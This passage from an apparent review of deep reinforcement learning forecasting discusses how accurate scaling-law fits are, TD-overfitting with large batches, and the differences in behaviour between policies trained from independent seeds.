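Averaged over four tasks, the error in the predicted data requirement was 10.0% at the settings used for the fit, 14.9% at settings between them and 18.0% at settings outside them. These errors are small enough for planning a budget but less reassuring for choosing between similar options. Putting all extra computation into a larger network required 11% more data than the recommended split between network size and updates, and putting it all into extra updates required 26% more. The 11% difference is smaller than the average extrapolation error, although an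 error that affects every setting equally would leave the ranking unchanged.

The rule for choosing the batch size was much less accurate. Its error was 48.9%, while a simpler formula had an error of 55.1%. The error matters less than its size suggests, because many batch sizes work almost equally well. A batch 2 to 4 times too large raised the data requirement by 18%, and one 8 to 16 times too small raised it by 52%.

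The best batch size depends on the network because of what Fu and colleagues call TD-overfitting. On a simulated humanoid crawling task, larger batches lowered the TD error on the training data for every network. But for networks 256 or 512 units wide, the error on held-out transitions stopped improving or rose. Wider networks could use larger batches before this happened. In a small network, fitting some transitions closely also changes the estimates used as targets for others. A larger batch makes each update more precise, so it harms those targets more consistently.

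To check this explanation, Fu and colleagues trained a second network to copy the main network's targets without influencing them. Even a large second network had a high held-out error when the main network was small, while a small second network could fit a large main network's targets fairly well. The quality of the targets therefore mattered more than the capacity of the network fitting them. Held-out TD error is an imperfect measure of accuracy, but here it is used to compare runs of similar algorithms, and the data requirements are independent evidence that oversized batches hurt.

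The two scaling papers share six authors, so the second is an extension of the first rather than an independent replication. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) criticizes earlier reinforcement learning studies for not validating the predictions of their fitted laws, and it argues against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary environments. This does not contradict the results on familiar control tasks. Fu and colleagues found that the best way to divide a budget varied by task, so a forecaster would first have to do a set of small runs for each new task.

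Forecasting which algorithm will perform best is harder than extending the curve of one algorithm. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, reports that performance rankings do not carry over consistently between small and large amounts of data, and that this has led a line of research to incorrect conclusions. The algorithm that does best in trials with little data may therefore be the wrong choice for a long run.

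### Equal returns from different policies

Neither the kernel test nor the scaling fits predict which policy an individual run will learn. The fits start from averages over seeds, which can hide large differences between runs. If half the runs score 1,000 and half score 0, the average is 500, but no run scores near that. *Let's Play Again* (2019) found that Atari agents trained from different seeds have diverse score distributions, and that this variability can affect which agent a researcher selects.

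Agents with identical scores can also behave differently. Suppose a maze has two equally short routes and each training run settles on one of them at random. A forecast of the return can be exact, but two independent runs will take different routes half the time. *Beyond Expected Return* (2023) gives the example of a robot gathering ingredients for breakfast. If it randomly changes its path in the same kitchen, it may endanger a user who expects its usual path, even though it completes the task every time. However, the paper's measurements compare repeated trials of one policy, not policies from different training runs.

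*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a measure for that comparison. For two policies π₁ and π₂ from independent runs of the same algorithm, the disagreement is

E[D(π₁(·|s), π₂(·|s))],

where D measures the difference between their action probabilities in state s. The average covers the states that the algorithm's trained policies tend to visit, so differences in situations that no trained agent reaches hardly count. The paper treats low disagreement as a goal in addition to high return.

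To forecast behaviour, we would need to measure this disagreement among runs with equal returns, then test whether it stays the same in larger runs. The scaling fits provide neither result. Gopalan and Thoppe's three linear DQN runs disagreed widely, but their returns differed and the example was built to show the effect, so we can't use it to estimate how much ordinary deep agents disagree.
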